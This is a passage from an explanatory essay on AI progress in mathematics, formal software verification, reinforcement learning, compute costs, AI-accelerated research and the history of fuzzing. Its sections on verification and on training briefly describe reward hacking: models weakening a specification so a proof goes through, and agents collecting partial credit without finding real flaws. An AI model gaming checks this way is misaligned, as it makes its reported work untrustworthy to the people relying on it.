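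Mathematicians also add truly new problems, and one solution often leads to another. Within days of the unit distance result, people used related techniques on other important problems. Four mathematicians, including Bloom, disproved the real-number version of another Erdős conjecture, which holds that a set of numbers must produce either many different sums or many different products. The question remains open for whole numbers.

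The October results were linked in the same way. Four other papers in the release cite the zeta function paper. Another paper shows that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions, and its proof depends on two more results from the same release. Solving one problem can make related problems easier to solve, which in the terms used for bugs raises their detection probability. The effect is weaker in software. Finding one flaw can lead people to similar mistakes elsewhere, but fixing a buffer overflow does not usually give them a better method for finding timing errors.

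Solutions can also remove many problems at once. The local smoothing conjecture implies two other central conjectures about waves and geometry, so a single proof settled all three. The proof that no method can beat n^2.25 ended decades of published improvements. Collections of open problems already need constant revision. *OpenFrontiers* (2026) reclassified four of its open problems that were resolved during 2026 and dropped another because the answer was already in the literature.

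Good questions may become scarce. Adamczewski and Bloom note that their benchmark measures the ability to solve problems but not to find them, and they quote Litt's remark that stating the crucial lemmas is often much harder than proving them. People may also lose interest in particular kinds of problems. Noga Alon of Princeton, who solved a few dozen Erdős problems over his career, has stopped trying because he sees no point now that AI solves them. If other mathematicians do the same, fewer problems on lists like Bloom's could be solved simply because fewer people are looking for solutions.

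## Proving software correct, and the limit set by specifications

Searching for bugs removes them one at a time, and a search that finds nothing doesn't show that none remain. Formal verification can show that a program is free of bugs, at least of certain kinds. Someone writes a specification, a precise statement of what the program must and must not do, and proves that the program meets it for every possible input. A proof assistant then checks the proof. Models that are good at proving theorems could therefore reduce the number of vulnerabilities without finding each one. Until recently, these proofs took too much work for almost all software. Models have greatly reduced that work, so deciding what to prove is now often harder than proving it.

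### A bounds-checked read

This function, in the language C, reads one number from an array, which is a row of n numbers in memory:

```
int read_at(int *a, size_t n, size_t i) {
    if (i < n) return a[i];
    return 0;
}
```

C counts positions from 0, so the valid ones run from 0 to n − 1. Without the check `i < n`, an attacker who controls i could make the function return whatever lies beyond the array, such as part of a password. A specification that forbids this is:

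*If a points to n numbers, then for every i the function reads no memory outside those n numbers.*

The proof has two cases. If i is less than n, the function reads position i, which is inside the array because a `size_t` is never negative. If i is n or more, the function doesn't access the array. These cases cover all 2^64 values that i can take on a 64-bit machine. Testing all of them on one array, at a billion values a second, would take almost 600 years.

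Attempting a proof can also expose a bug. Suppose the programmer had declared n and i as `int`, which allows negative numbers. Then i = −1 would pass the check, and the function would read the memory just before the array. The proof would fail in the first case, because i < n would no longer guarantee that position i is inside the array.

The guarantee is narrow, though. A function that always returned 0 would also meet the specification, since it reads nothing. To rule that out, the specification must also require the function to return a[i] whenever i is less than n. Even then, the proof assumes that a points to n numbers. If another part of the program passes n = 100 with an array of 10, the function can read outside the array and the theorem does not apply. The theorem also doesn't prevent errors if the compiler has a bug, if another part of the program frees the array while the function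 is running, or if the caller asks for the wrong customer's balance at a valid position.

### The cost before language models

The best-known verified program is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system) whose developers completed the main proof in 2009. It has about 8,700 lines of C. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying it took 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years. That is about 23 lines of proof for each line of C, and about 435 lines of C per person-year. At the same rate, verifying the 2.8 million lines of the Linux kernel that OpenAI's models searched in November 2026 would have taken about 6,400 person-years.

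In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to make such proofs far cheaper and to increase demand for them, since they could replace human review of AI-written code.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

Less than a year later, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic did the work with a start-up called Theorem.

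All the libraries were in OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service, so they already had small test programs that pass generated inputs to one part of the library. The researchers automatically converted these tests into specifications instead of writing hundreds by hand. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved that 239 such test programs exit normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion, on any input under 64 MB. The proofs cover every one of those inputs, while a fuzzer can try only some of them because the number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits.

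The proofs cover the compiled program, the instructions a processor runs, so they hold even if the compiler has bugs. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts their total length at about 180 million lines for Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean. A program with 18,000 instructions took about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. The proofs are therefore no more concise than seL4's, but people no longer have to write them.

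Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and drafted fixes for them. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Verification therefore increases the number of bugs found at first. Once a proof about a program is complete, no later model can find a bug that it rules out in that program unless an assumption behind the proof is false.

Galois, a verification company, calls proving a system correct "the last patch you need" in *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This*. That is true only of the property someone has proved, and only until the code changes. The next release needs a new proof, although developers may be able to reuse much of the old one.

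### From crashes to secrecy

Proving that software is secure is more ambitious than proving that it won't crash. In November 2026 Google DeepMind proved several security properties of libsignal, the code behind the encrypted messaging app Signal (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026, *AlphaProof Code*). One is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a user's current keys still can't read earlier messages.

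People guided an AI agent that wrote the specifications, and other agents then worked on the proofs without help. They produced about 6.5 million lines of Lean in four weeks. The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines that no proof covers, which contain the specifications and a description of how the processor behaves. A mistake in those lines could make the proofs worthless, but there are few enough of them for people to read.

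EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that DeepMind verified a small program built to exercise one-to-one sessions and messages, so the proofs don't cover all of libsignal.

### Tests that include the specification

Most theorem-proving tests supply the statement to prove, and by August 2026 one system had proved every problem in PutnamBench. Verifying software from scratch also requires writing the specification and the program. *CLEVER* (2025) tests all three steps on 161 short programming tasks. A system reads a description in English, writes a specification in Lean and proves it equivalent to a human-written one. It then writes the program and proves that the program meets the human-written specification.

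In 2025 the best systems completed one task out of 161. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, gave the same tasks to agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and the open-weight model Kimi K2.5:

| Work required | Best result in 2025 | Best result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Write a specification and prove it equivalent to the reference | 3 of 161 | 67 of 161, over several runs |
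| Write a program and prove that it meets the reference | 14 of 161 | 92% of tasks with a sound reference |
| Both | 1 of 161 | 59 of 161 |

Part of the rise may come from differences in set-up, because the 2025 systems had a ten-minute limit and the newer agents had better tools for working in Lean. For comparison, *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* cites a specialised prover that scored 54% when it was given finished programs and only had to prove them correct.

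The table is poor evidence that specifications are now the weak point, because 80 of the 161 reference specifications turned out to be faulty. CLEVER's creators accepted all of these findings. Many references were too loose, for example because they didn't define the program's behaviour on unusual inputs. A model that wrote a correct specification could not prove it equivalent to a wrong one. Claude's specifications were arguably valid for 159 of the 161 tasks, and on tasks without such faults the best agent completed the whole chain 96% of the time.

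The models therefore did much better than their scores indicated, and people had made mistakes in half the specifications, even though the programs were only a few lines long. The figure of 159 is less certain than the rest because it relies on Claude's own verdicts, which the researchers checked for evident errors. The tasks are also far easier than specifying a browser or a payment system. *VERINA* (2025), a similar benchmark, tests specifications as well as trying to prove them correct, which makes its results less dependent on a single reference.

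### When nobody has written the specification

Anthropic could cover 123 libraries because "does not crash" means much the same for every program. Some other programs can also be checked against an existing specification. For example, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows the published standard for its file format.

Most software has no such document. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with programs that break the unwritten rules for how they should work. For example, a banking app might let a customer transfer a negative amount and so take money from someone else's account. This wouldn't crash the app, so a proof that the app never crashes would still hold. Anthropic tried four ways of using models to find such bugs, and the simplest worked best.

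Some requirements may never have a precise form. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) compares software to a car. A database is like the engine, with a clear job that can be described mathematically. A user interface is like the seat, which designers judge by guidelines, taste and what customers ask for. Keles is optimistic about proofs for software like databases but considers full verification of software like user interfaces hopeless.

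This limits how many of the remaining vulnerabilities verification can eliminate. Proofs could nearly eliminate memory errors in a well-maintained library but leave its logic bugs for searchers to find.

### When the specification is wrong

A valid proof of the wrong statement can look just like success. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from a study of models that translate mathematics into Lean. The researchers deliberately supplied a false step, "3^x = 5, so 3^(x+2) = 51". The right answer is 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the value by 9. One model produced a Lean statement in which x was a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became provable.

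Models make similar mistakes with software. When researchers asked Claude to specify how the database etcd keeps its copies in agreement, it returned essentially the specification from the paper that introduced the general method. The result passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code. In that test, leading models' specifications scored nearly 100% for syntax but about 46% for matching the real program. In another study, 89.5% of an agent's Lean statements of graduate-level mathematics compiled, but only 60.5% had the intended meaning.

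These results are much worse than Claude's on CLEVER, probably because the systems are far more complicated and the specification has to describe existing code. Training can add to the problem if developers reward a model for finishing proofs, because weakening the statement may be easier than fixing the bug.

People can check the specifications, which are much shorter than the proofs. In *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, El Louadi (2026) measured this for ten results in mathematics and computer science that OpenAI published in August. The Lean proofs were 379 times as long as the statements people had to check. But the statements included 218 definitions written specially for these results, and only experts can judge whether such definitions are right. Four weeks later, people still disagreed about whether one of the ten formal statements meant what OpenAI claimed.

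### What lies outside the proof

Even when the specification is correct, a proof guarantees that software meets it only if the rest of the system behaves as the proof assumes. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified distributed systems, programs that run across several computers, and found 16 bugs. Most involved false assumptions about how the verified code interacts with unverified parts of the system, such as the operating system or the network. The array example fails in the same way when a caller passes the wrong n.

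Anthropic's proofs don't cover problems with threads (parts of a program that run at the same time), with code that a program loads as it starts, or with faulty hardware. They also apply to RISC-V, a type of processor that few people use to run these libraries. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, explains why code for the x86 processors in most PCs and servers is harder to verify. The standard function for comparing two pieces of text has 14 instructions in a simple RISC-V version, but the x86 version that Leip's team had to verify has 316, with 45 jumps between parts of the code.

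The team nevertheless proved a security property for complete runs of an x86 program, about six weeks after starting the project. The proof covers only single-threaded programs, and it assumes a particular processor and no outside interference with the program. Better models could probably remove many of these restrictions, since the obstacle is mostly the amount of detail. More proving would not make up for a missing specification, because a proof can't establish what the program should do.

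### Can models write and test specifications?

Models can help with that too. Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, asked Claude Opus 5.5 to formalise part of the company's software. According to Tolmach and Klaus, a couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of bug fixes. The specifications didn't have to be perfect, because a person can confirm a bug without trusting the specification that exposed it, though it is much harder to confirm that no bugs remain.

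One way to test a specification is to break the program on purpose. If `read_at` always returned 0, the specification that only forbids reading outside the array would still hold, which shows that it is too weak. *AlphaProof Code* (Schock, 2026) reports a similar test, in which DeepMind put back two bugs that developers had fixed in Signal's code, and the system proved each altered version insecure. The specifications were therefore strict enough to catch both, though two known bugs are a small sample.

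Another way is to run a specification, or a program proved to match it, alongside the real software. Anthropic had Claude write an interpreter for part of Python, with a proof that it meets a formal description of the language. The researchers then ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both this interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed 99.95% of the time, so they differed on up to about 850 programs. According to OpenNET, all of these were known special cases. This method works only when there is already a trusted program to compare against.

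A better model could draft more accurate specifications and think of more ways to break them, which should ease part of this limit. But some descriptions have several reasonable meanings. In 13 of the CLEVER tasks with sound references, a model's specification differed from the reference and both were defensible. When the researchers asked Claude to list every acceptable reading of 105 tasks, it wrote 290 specifications, and only 15 matched the reference. For `read_at`, someone has to decide whether a request beyond the end of the array should return 0 or stop the program, and the right choice depends on what the program is for.

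## What drives further gains, and what could stop them

Once people have defined a correct answer, a computer can check a model's attempts, and developers can train the model on the ones that pass. MIT Technology Review credits this form of reinforcement learning with driving gains in coding and mathematics, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The method works as long as developers have tasks that the model solves some of the time and enough computing power to run the attempts.

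### Training on checked answers

Suppose a model makes 16 attempts to prove a theorem in Lean, and Lean accepts four. Each accepted proof scores 1 and each rejected one scores 0, so the average is 0.25. The training software then adjusts the model to make the four accepted proofs, which scored above the average, more likely and the 12 rejected ones less likely. This is a simplified version of a method that the Chinese company DeepSeek published in 2024. After training on many thousands of theorems, the model also gets better at ones it has never seen, and nobody has to write proofs for it to copy. For vulnerabilities, training can use CyberGym's check, which requires an input that crashes the old program but not the repaired one.

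If all 16 attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. The same happens if all 16 succeed. When each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group contains both a success and a failure is 1 − p^16 − (1 − p)^16:

| Chance of success per attempt | Groups of 16 that teach the model something |
|---|---|
| 99% | 15% |
| 50% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 81% |
| 1% | 15% |
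| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 0.01% | 0.16% |
| 0 | None |

As the model improves, it therefore stops learning from the easy training tasks, and developers have to add harder ones. Each improvement also makes some harder tasks useful, for example by raising the model's chance of solving them from 0.1% to 10%. Progress can continue as long as the tasks get harder gradually. It can stall if the next tasks are so much harder that the model never solves one.

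### When every attempt fails

Developers have several ways to get a model started on a task it never solves, such as training it on easier variants. For each of the hardest Olympiad problems, AlphaProof generated many variants and trained on those first. For instance, a model that can't prove a claim for every whole number n may be able to prove it for n = 2, or for every n with an extra assumption.

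Splitting a proof into lemmas also helps, because the model can prove some of them even if it never completes the whole proof. Another method is to start from a known solution and gradually reveal less of it. For a ten-step proof, developers might give the model the first nine steps, then eight, then seven. For an old vulnerability, they can first describe the flaw and name the file, then remove the description, then make the model search the whole program.

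Partial credit is riskier. An agent could earn some credit for reaching the faulty function, more for crashing the program, and full credit for taking control of it. But an agent rewarded for reaching any new code can collect credit without finding a flaw, and a model rewarded for each lemma can prove trivial ones. It is hard to tell which steps deserve credit unless someone already knows the solution.

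A failed attempt can also contain useful information, such as an error message from Lean. Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a 2026 method, uses this feedback to let a model teach itself from its mistakes, instead of training it only on whether an attempt succeeded.

All these methods are easiest to apply when someone already knows the answer. For a famous open problem, developers can train models on variants and related results, but the skills may not carry over.

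### New abilities or more reliable old ones?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can teach a model something it could not do before. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yang Yue and colleagues compared models before and after this training on maths, coding and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models often solved more problems when both were given hundreds of attempts.

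For example, suppose an untrained model solves problem A in 5% of attempts and problem B in 1%. Training raises A to 90% but lowers B to zero, because the model now always uses the approach that works on A. The trained model does far better with a single attempt at each problem. But with 256 attempts at each, the untrained model almost certainly solves A and has a 92% chance of solving B, which the trained model never solves.

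A month later, researchers at Nvidia reported the opposite in *ProRL* (2025). They trained a small model for much longer and on more varied tasks, including logic puzzles. The trained model solved some tasks that the original model failed no matter how many attempts it was given. Short training runs may therefore partly explain the earlier result. Neither paper tested the largest models.

The distinction between better reliability and new ability also matters less for long tasks. If a model gets each of 20 steps right 80% of the time, it completes the whole task in about 1% of attempts. At 98% per step, it completes the task 67% of the time. Training that only made the model more reliable at each step would look like a new ability to anyone who tested the whole task.

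Early results at the leading companies were good but not spectacular. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) had thought that much more reinforcement learning might bring very fast progress in 2025. METR's time horizon doubled about every 135 days, faster than the 185 days in 2024, but there were no very large jumps.

The evidence from 2026 is harder to interpret. Training on known vulnerabilities helped the Arizona State team's models find more kernel flaws, but the untrained models might have found many of those additional flaws with more attempts. GPT-6 Astra reliably solved two Erdős problems that older models had failed to solve. That looks like a new ability, but Astra may differ from the older models in many ways besides this kind of training.

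### More attempts, or more computing per attempt

The chance of solving a single problem rises quickly with the number of attempts, as the formula for repeated searches predicts, but the share of a whole test that gets solved rises much more slowly, because the problems that remain are the hard ones. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved 82.4% of miniF2F with 32 attempts at each problem and 88.9% with 8,192. Over those eight doublings, each doubling removed on average less than 6% of the remaining failures.

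The best-documented example in security comes from Sean Heelan, the researcher who found a new Linux flaw with o3 in 2025. Heelan first tested how often models found a similar flaw that was already known, with 100 runs each:

| Model and code supplied | Runs that found the flaw | Runs needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, relevant code only | 0 | Unknown |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, relevant code only | 3 | 23 |
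| o3, relevant code only | 8 | 9 |
| o3, about 12,000 lines | 1 | 69 |

The new flaw turned up during the runs on the larger body of code. The samples are small, and one success in 100 could easily have been none or three. Still, giving o3 more code to read seems to have reduced the chance of success much more than replacing o3 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet did.

Letting a model work for longer on each attempt also helps. In March 2026, AISI reported that agents attacking its simulated company networks made up to 59% more progress when their limit was raised from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off. Newer models brought a bigger gain. With the limit fixed at 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on a 32-step network rose over 18 months from 1.7 with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to 9.8 with Claude Opus 4.6.

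### The price of a rare success

Suppose each attempt at a hard problem costs $5 and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. A success then costs $50,000 on average, but there is a 37% chance that the first 10,000 attempts all fail. A 95% chance of at least one success requires about 30,000 attempts, which cost $150,000.

This price should fall quickly. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, measured the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of maths, science and games of skill. Since 2023, that price has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report that scoring 75% on a multiple-choice science exam cost about 30 cents a question with an OpenAI model from January 2025, and 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna less than 18 months later.

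The fall is fastest when a score is new, at a rate of 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold two years later. Lbath and colleagues use the same figure of 4.7 in their long-run projection for security findings, so that projection is cautious by comparison. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found a fall of between five- and tenfold a year. After two years, the $50,000 success would cost:

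| Fall in price per year | Cost after two years |
|---|---|
| 4.7-fold (scores first reached two years ago) | $2,260 |
| 5-fold (low end for Gundlach and colleagues) | $2,000 |
| 10-fold (high end for Gundlach and colleagues) | $500 |
| 13-fold (average for Roodman) | $296 |
| 75-fold, slowing steadily to 4.7-fold | About $140 |

None of these studies measured the price of a vulnerability or a proof. The table assumes that a cheaper model with the same benchmark score has the same 1-in-10,000 chance, which may be false. A cheap model can match an expensive one on ordinary questions and still have no chance on the hardest. The system based on Kimi K3 solved none of First Proof's ten problems. Prices also depend on business decisions. Nils H. Lehr, a reader who commented on the article, pointed out that AI companies lose money and may be subsidising their users.

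The cost of checking does not fall at the same rate as the cost of computing. Suppose one of 10,000 attempts is a real find, and an automatic check passes it along with one in 1,000 of the false ones. A person then has to review about 11 candidates. At $100 each, that comes to $1,100, which adds only about 2% to a computing bill of $50,000. But once computing costs fall to $296, checking makes up almost four fifths of the total, and free computing would save only the remaining fifth.

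A better model can cut the average cost per success much faster than cheaper computing can. If it raises the chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 at the same $5 per attempt, that cost drops at once from $50,000 to $500. Prices falling 13-fold a year would take almost two years to have the same effect.

### Computing power, training tasks and people

Companies are increasing their spending faster than the industry is adding computing power. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that each year the cost of training the leading models rises 3.5-fold, while the total computing power of the AI chips sold per quarter grows 2.5-fold. The largest training runs must therefore take a growing share of the supply, or something else must replace them. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026), demand for chips still exceeds supply, and Anthropic's spending on computing, which is growing fourfold a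 year, reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, annual spending of $40 billion would reach $640 billion in two years.

That growth rate probably can't last long, but Epoch AI expects the trends in training costs and data centres to continue until 2030. Even if those trends ended sooner, better training methods and cheaper models would still bring gains for a while, so a shortage of computing power is more likely to slow progress than to end it.

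The supply of training tasks is another limit. Reinforcement learning doesn't need solutions, so any precise mathematical statement can serve as a task, and models can translate or invent millions of them. In security, every fixed vulnerability can become a task, and the vulnerability catalogue gained almost 90,000 records in the first ten months of 2026. But a person or model has to turn each record into a working copy of the unfixed program with a reliable check, and many records describe much the same simple mistakes. Developers need tasks near the limit of what a model can do, which are the rarest.

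Researchers can plant flaws in software, as the organisers of DARPA's contest did. This gives an unlimited supply of examples with known answers, although a model may learn to spot planted flaws better than natural ones.

People are already the tightest limit in some places. In November, maintainers had thousands of AI-generated reports of flaws that had not been fixed, and experts still have to read the definitions in a long formal proof. More computing power makes these backlogs longer. The backlogs reduce how many flaws are fixed and how many results are accepted, but not what the models can find.

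### AI that speeds up AI research

If AI helps researchers build better AI, the resulting gains could outweigh several of these limits. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic looking for evidence of this and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at roughly twice their earlier pace on well-defined tasks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

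The figure is uncertain. The speed-up ranged from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4-fold when METR included other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the 80%.

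The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, nevertheless changed its forecast a few days later. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take METR's estimates to mean that progress is now 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a large effect by November below 4%. They all now expect that, unless companies deliberately slow down, AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. If they are right, a lasting plateau in vulnerability-finding or theorem-proving before then is unlikely.

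By contrast, Google DeepMind's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of the company's AI research, although AI had automated some parts of it. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, Decrypt reported. But by late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, was calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International.

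The two companies may differ, or the effect may have grown quickly that autumn. The companies also measured different things. An assistant can write most of a company's code without speeding up its progress much if researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple formula to show how large this effect could be:

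progress in methods ∝ √(research labour × computing power for experiments)

With a fixed amount of computing power, doubling the rate at which methods improve takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Better models also come from more computing power for training, so Cotra estimates that doubling overall progress requires methods to improve two to three times as fast, which takes four to nine times as much labour. Anthropic's staff informally report a 12-fold gain from their internal models.

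By the same formula, if AI multiplied research labour by 100 and the computing power for experiments stayed the same, methods would advance only ten times as fast. Cotra adds that researchers use up the easy ideas sooner when they work faster, so AI's help has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. The same depletion limits a search for bugs. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR has so far seen no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration.

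AI has done less well in direct tests of its ability as a researcher. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked leading models to invent a training method as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, which the models had never seen. The models could run experiments costing thousands of dollars, but the best attempt achieved only 15% of the human-made method's improvement. The test was an early version and covered only one method, but the result suggests that AI can speed up researchers a great deal before it can replace them.

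### Checkable and open-ended work

AI research involves many decisions that computers can't check. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had leading agents carry out their own research projects, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Kapoor and colleagues argue that most tests of whether AI can improve itself miss this gap because they include only tasks with easily checked answers.

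Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, argues that AI can be worse at a task without improving more slowly at it. Todd estimates that AI is only a couple of years behind on work that is hard to check. Whether work can be checked is also a matter of degree, because developers can often get a useful signal by waiting longer or asking more judges. Skills learned on checkable tasks also partly carry over. Todd accepts that a few abilities, including research taste and creative writing, may be improving more slowly than average.

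A rejected paper shows that AI is behind, but researchers would have to run the same test at least twice to show that the gap is growing. Until they do, the evidence that the gap will last is much weaker than the evidence that it exists.

Both security and mathematics include work of each kind:

| | A computer can check | People have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Whether an input crashes a program; whether an attack takes over a test machine; whether a program meets a written specification | Whether a bug endangers anyone; what a program should do when nobody has written it down; which redesign would prevent the most future bugs |
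| Mathematics | Whether a proof establishes a formal statement; whether a counterexample works; whether a numerical answer is right | Whether the formal statement means what its author intended; which questions are worth asking; which definitions would make a good theory |

The plateau forecast mostly concerns the middle column, where training on checked answers works best. A lasting gap would therefore do little to stop models from finding more memory errors or proving more existing conjectures. It would matter for logic bugs, which depend on unwritten rules, and for mathematics that needs a new theory.

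Some work that a computer can't check directly can still be made partly checkable. Nobody can mark a new definition as right or wrong, but a computer can check whether it leads to a proof that the old definitions did not. Similarly, a company that writes down the rules for its payment system makes some of its logic bugs checkable. The feedback is slow and expensive in both cases. A mathematician may take years to learn whether a theory was worth developing, while Lean can check a short proof in seconds.

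## What fuzzers and static analysers did after their first successes

Fuzzers and static analysers also found a flood of bugs when people first ran them on old software. Both floods eased, but for different reasons. Fuzzers ran short of bugs they could reach or detect, while static analysers kept finding more errors than developers were willing to deal with.

### From a thunderstorm to OSS-Fuzz

In 1988, Barton Miller of the University of Wisconsin was working from home over a phone line during a storm. Lightning garbled some of the characters, and many programs crashed. Linux Pro Magazine's *Fuzzing and the quest for safer software* recounts how Miller then had students investigate by feeding random characters to Unix utilities, small programs for everyday tasks such as sorting text. The students crashed between a quarter and a third of the utilities.

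Random input works badly on programs that expect a particular format. If a program rejects any file that doesn't start with the right four bytes, a random file passes about once in 4.3 billion tries. AFL, which Michał Zalewski released in 2013, records which parts of the program each input runs. It changes an input slightly, runs the program, and keeps the changed input if it reached new code. If the program checks the four bytes one at a time, each correct byte reaches new code, so AFL keeps it. A fuzzer that sets one of the four bytes, chosen at random, to a random value then needs about 1,000 tries per byte, or 4,000 in all, which is about a millionth as many as with random files.

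In 2016 Google launched OSS-Fuzz, a service that keeps fuzzing programs as their developers change them. By 2024 it covered more than 1,250 open-source projects, according to *Fixing Security Vulnerabilities with AI in OSS-Fuzz* (2024), and had reported over 400 bugs in the video software ffmpeg alone. The syzbot system continuously fuzzes operating system kernels.

### Bursts and lulls

*An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (Ding and Le Goues, 2021) analysed 23,907 bugs that OSS-Fuzz found in 316 projects between May 2016 and October 2020. Fuzzing usually produces many bug reports when it begins, according to the security newsletter tl;dr sec. Afterwards, in many of the projects with more than 200 bugs, long quiet periods alternated with short bursts of new finds, rather than finds simply declining.

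The service exaggerates this pattern because it gives more computing power to tests that are reaching new code. A period with few discoveries therefore partly reflects less searching.

The median bug was found five days after it first appeared in the tested program. Ding and Le Goues describe these waiting times as exponential, as one would expect if all bugs were equally easy to find, but their figures suggest a longer tail. Half of the 3,139 "flaky" bugs, which a test cannot reliably reproduce, took at least 34 days to find, and half of the 2,829 other bugs that made a program run too long took at least 32. These slower halves make up about an eighth of all the bugs, whereas an exponential curve with a median of five days would put only about 1% beyond a month.

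The three kinds of bug that took longest to find were also the three most common, so they made up a substantial share of the bugs found. Most of them, though, could only crash or stall a program.

The bugs may also have been much older than five days. *What Happens When We Fuzz?* (2023) traced OSS-Fuzz bugs back to the changes that introduced them and found a median lifespan of 324 days. The two figures can both be right if many bugs sat in old code until someone wrote a test that reached it, and the fuzzer then found them within days.

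Developers fixed most of the bugs quickly. The median fix took 5.3 days, and 90% of the fixes came within 90 days. For the most dangerous kind, which lets an attacker write outside a buffer, the median was 2.8 days. But 22% of the bugs were still unfixed when the researchers collected the data, including 86% of the flaky ones.

Hardly any of these bugs appear in the CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities. Ding and Le Goues could link only 98 of them to a CVE record, partly because most were not serious and partly because few people applied for a record. The rise in CVE records in 2026 is therefore hard to compare with the surge in bugs found by fuzzing.

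### What ended the lulls

The study does not trace each burst to a cause, but several kinds of change can restart discovery.

One improvement is a better way of noticing errors. A program that reads one byte past the end of an array usually keeps running, so a fuzzer that only watches for crashes will miss the bug however often it triggers it. Developers can add a sanitizer, which stops the program as soon as it misuses memory. The chance of detecting the bug then rises from almost zero to the chance of triggering it. This matters for serious flaws such as Heartbleed, which let attackers read private keys from servers and went unfixed for two years. About 14% of the bugs in the study were unsafe reads of this general kind.

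New fuzz targets, the small test programs that pass inputs to one part of the software, can reach code that no fuzzer has run before. In Google's *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (2024), language models wrote new targets for projects that had already been fuzzed for hundreds of thousands of hours, and these targets led to 26 vulnerabilities. One, in the encryption library OpenSSL, had probably been there for 20 years, and Google believes the existing targets could never have found it. Another was in a function of the library cJSON that already had a target. The fuzzer could already reach that code, so the new target probably raised a small chance of finding the bug.

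Fixing a bug can also expose others. If a program crashes on almost every input, the fuzzer rarely reaches later code. Of the 16,211 bugs that OSS-Fuzz checked for this problem, 11% blocked further tests. Developers took a median of 12 days to fix these, compared with four for other bugs, so some lulls in bug discovery may have lasted longer than necessary.

New code gives a fuzzer more bugs to find without making the fuzzer any better. According to tl;dr sec, 40% of OSS-Fuzz's finds were in new changes that had not yet reached a stable release, and about half of the exploitable vulnerabilities found in Chrome in 2019 were in code less than a year old. By Stenberg's test, these figures are consistent with a shrinking stock of old flaws. Yet in 2026 Mythos Preview helped find 271 flaws in Firefox, another heavily fuzzed browser. The age of the finds can show that one search method is running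 out of flaws it can detect, even when another method could still find many.

Fuzzing still easily finds bugs in software that nobody has fuzzed before. *Tips for more effective fuzz testing with AFL++* (null program, 2025), written by someone who has fuzzed about 1,000 projects, reports that a first attempt on a program with complex input usually reveals at least one bug. More than 35 years after Miller began work on fuzzing, this inexpensive, well-known method had left easy bugs in place because someone still had to set it up for each program.

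### Static analysis and the limits of attention

A static analyser checks code against rules, for example that a program which locks a file must later unlock it. It needs no test inputs, so it can cover code that a fuzzer never reaches, but it often reports errors that cannot happen.

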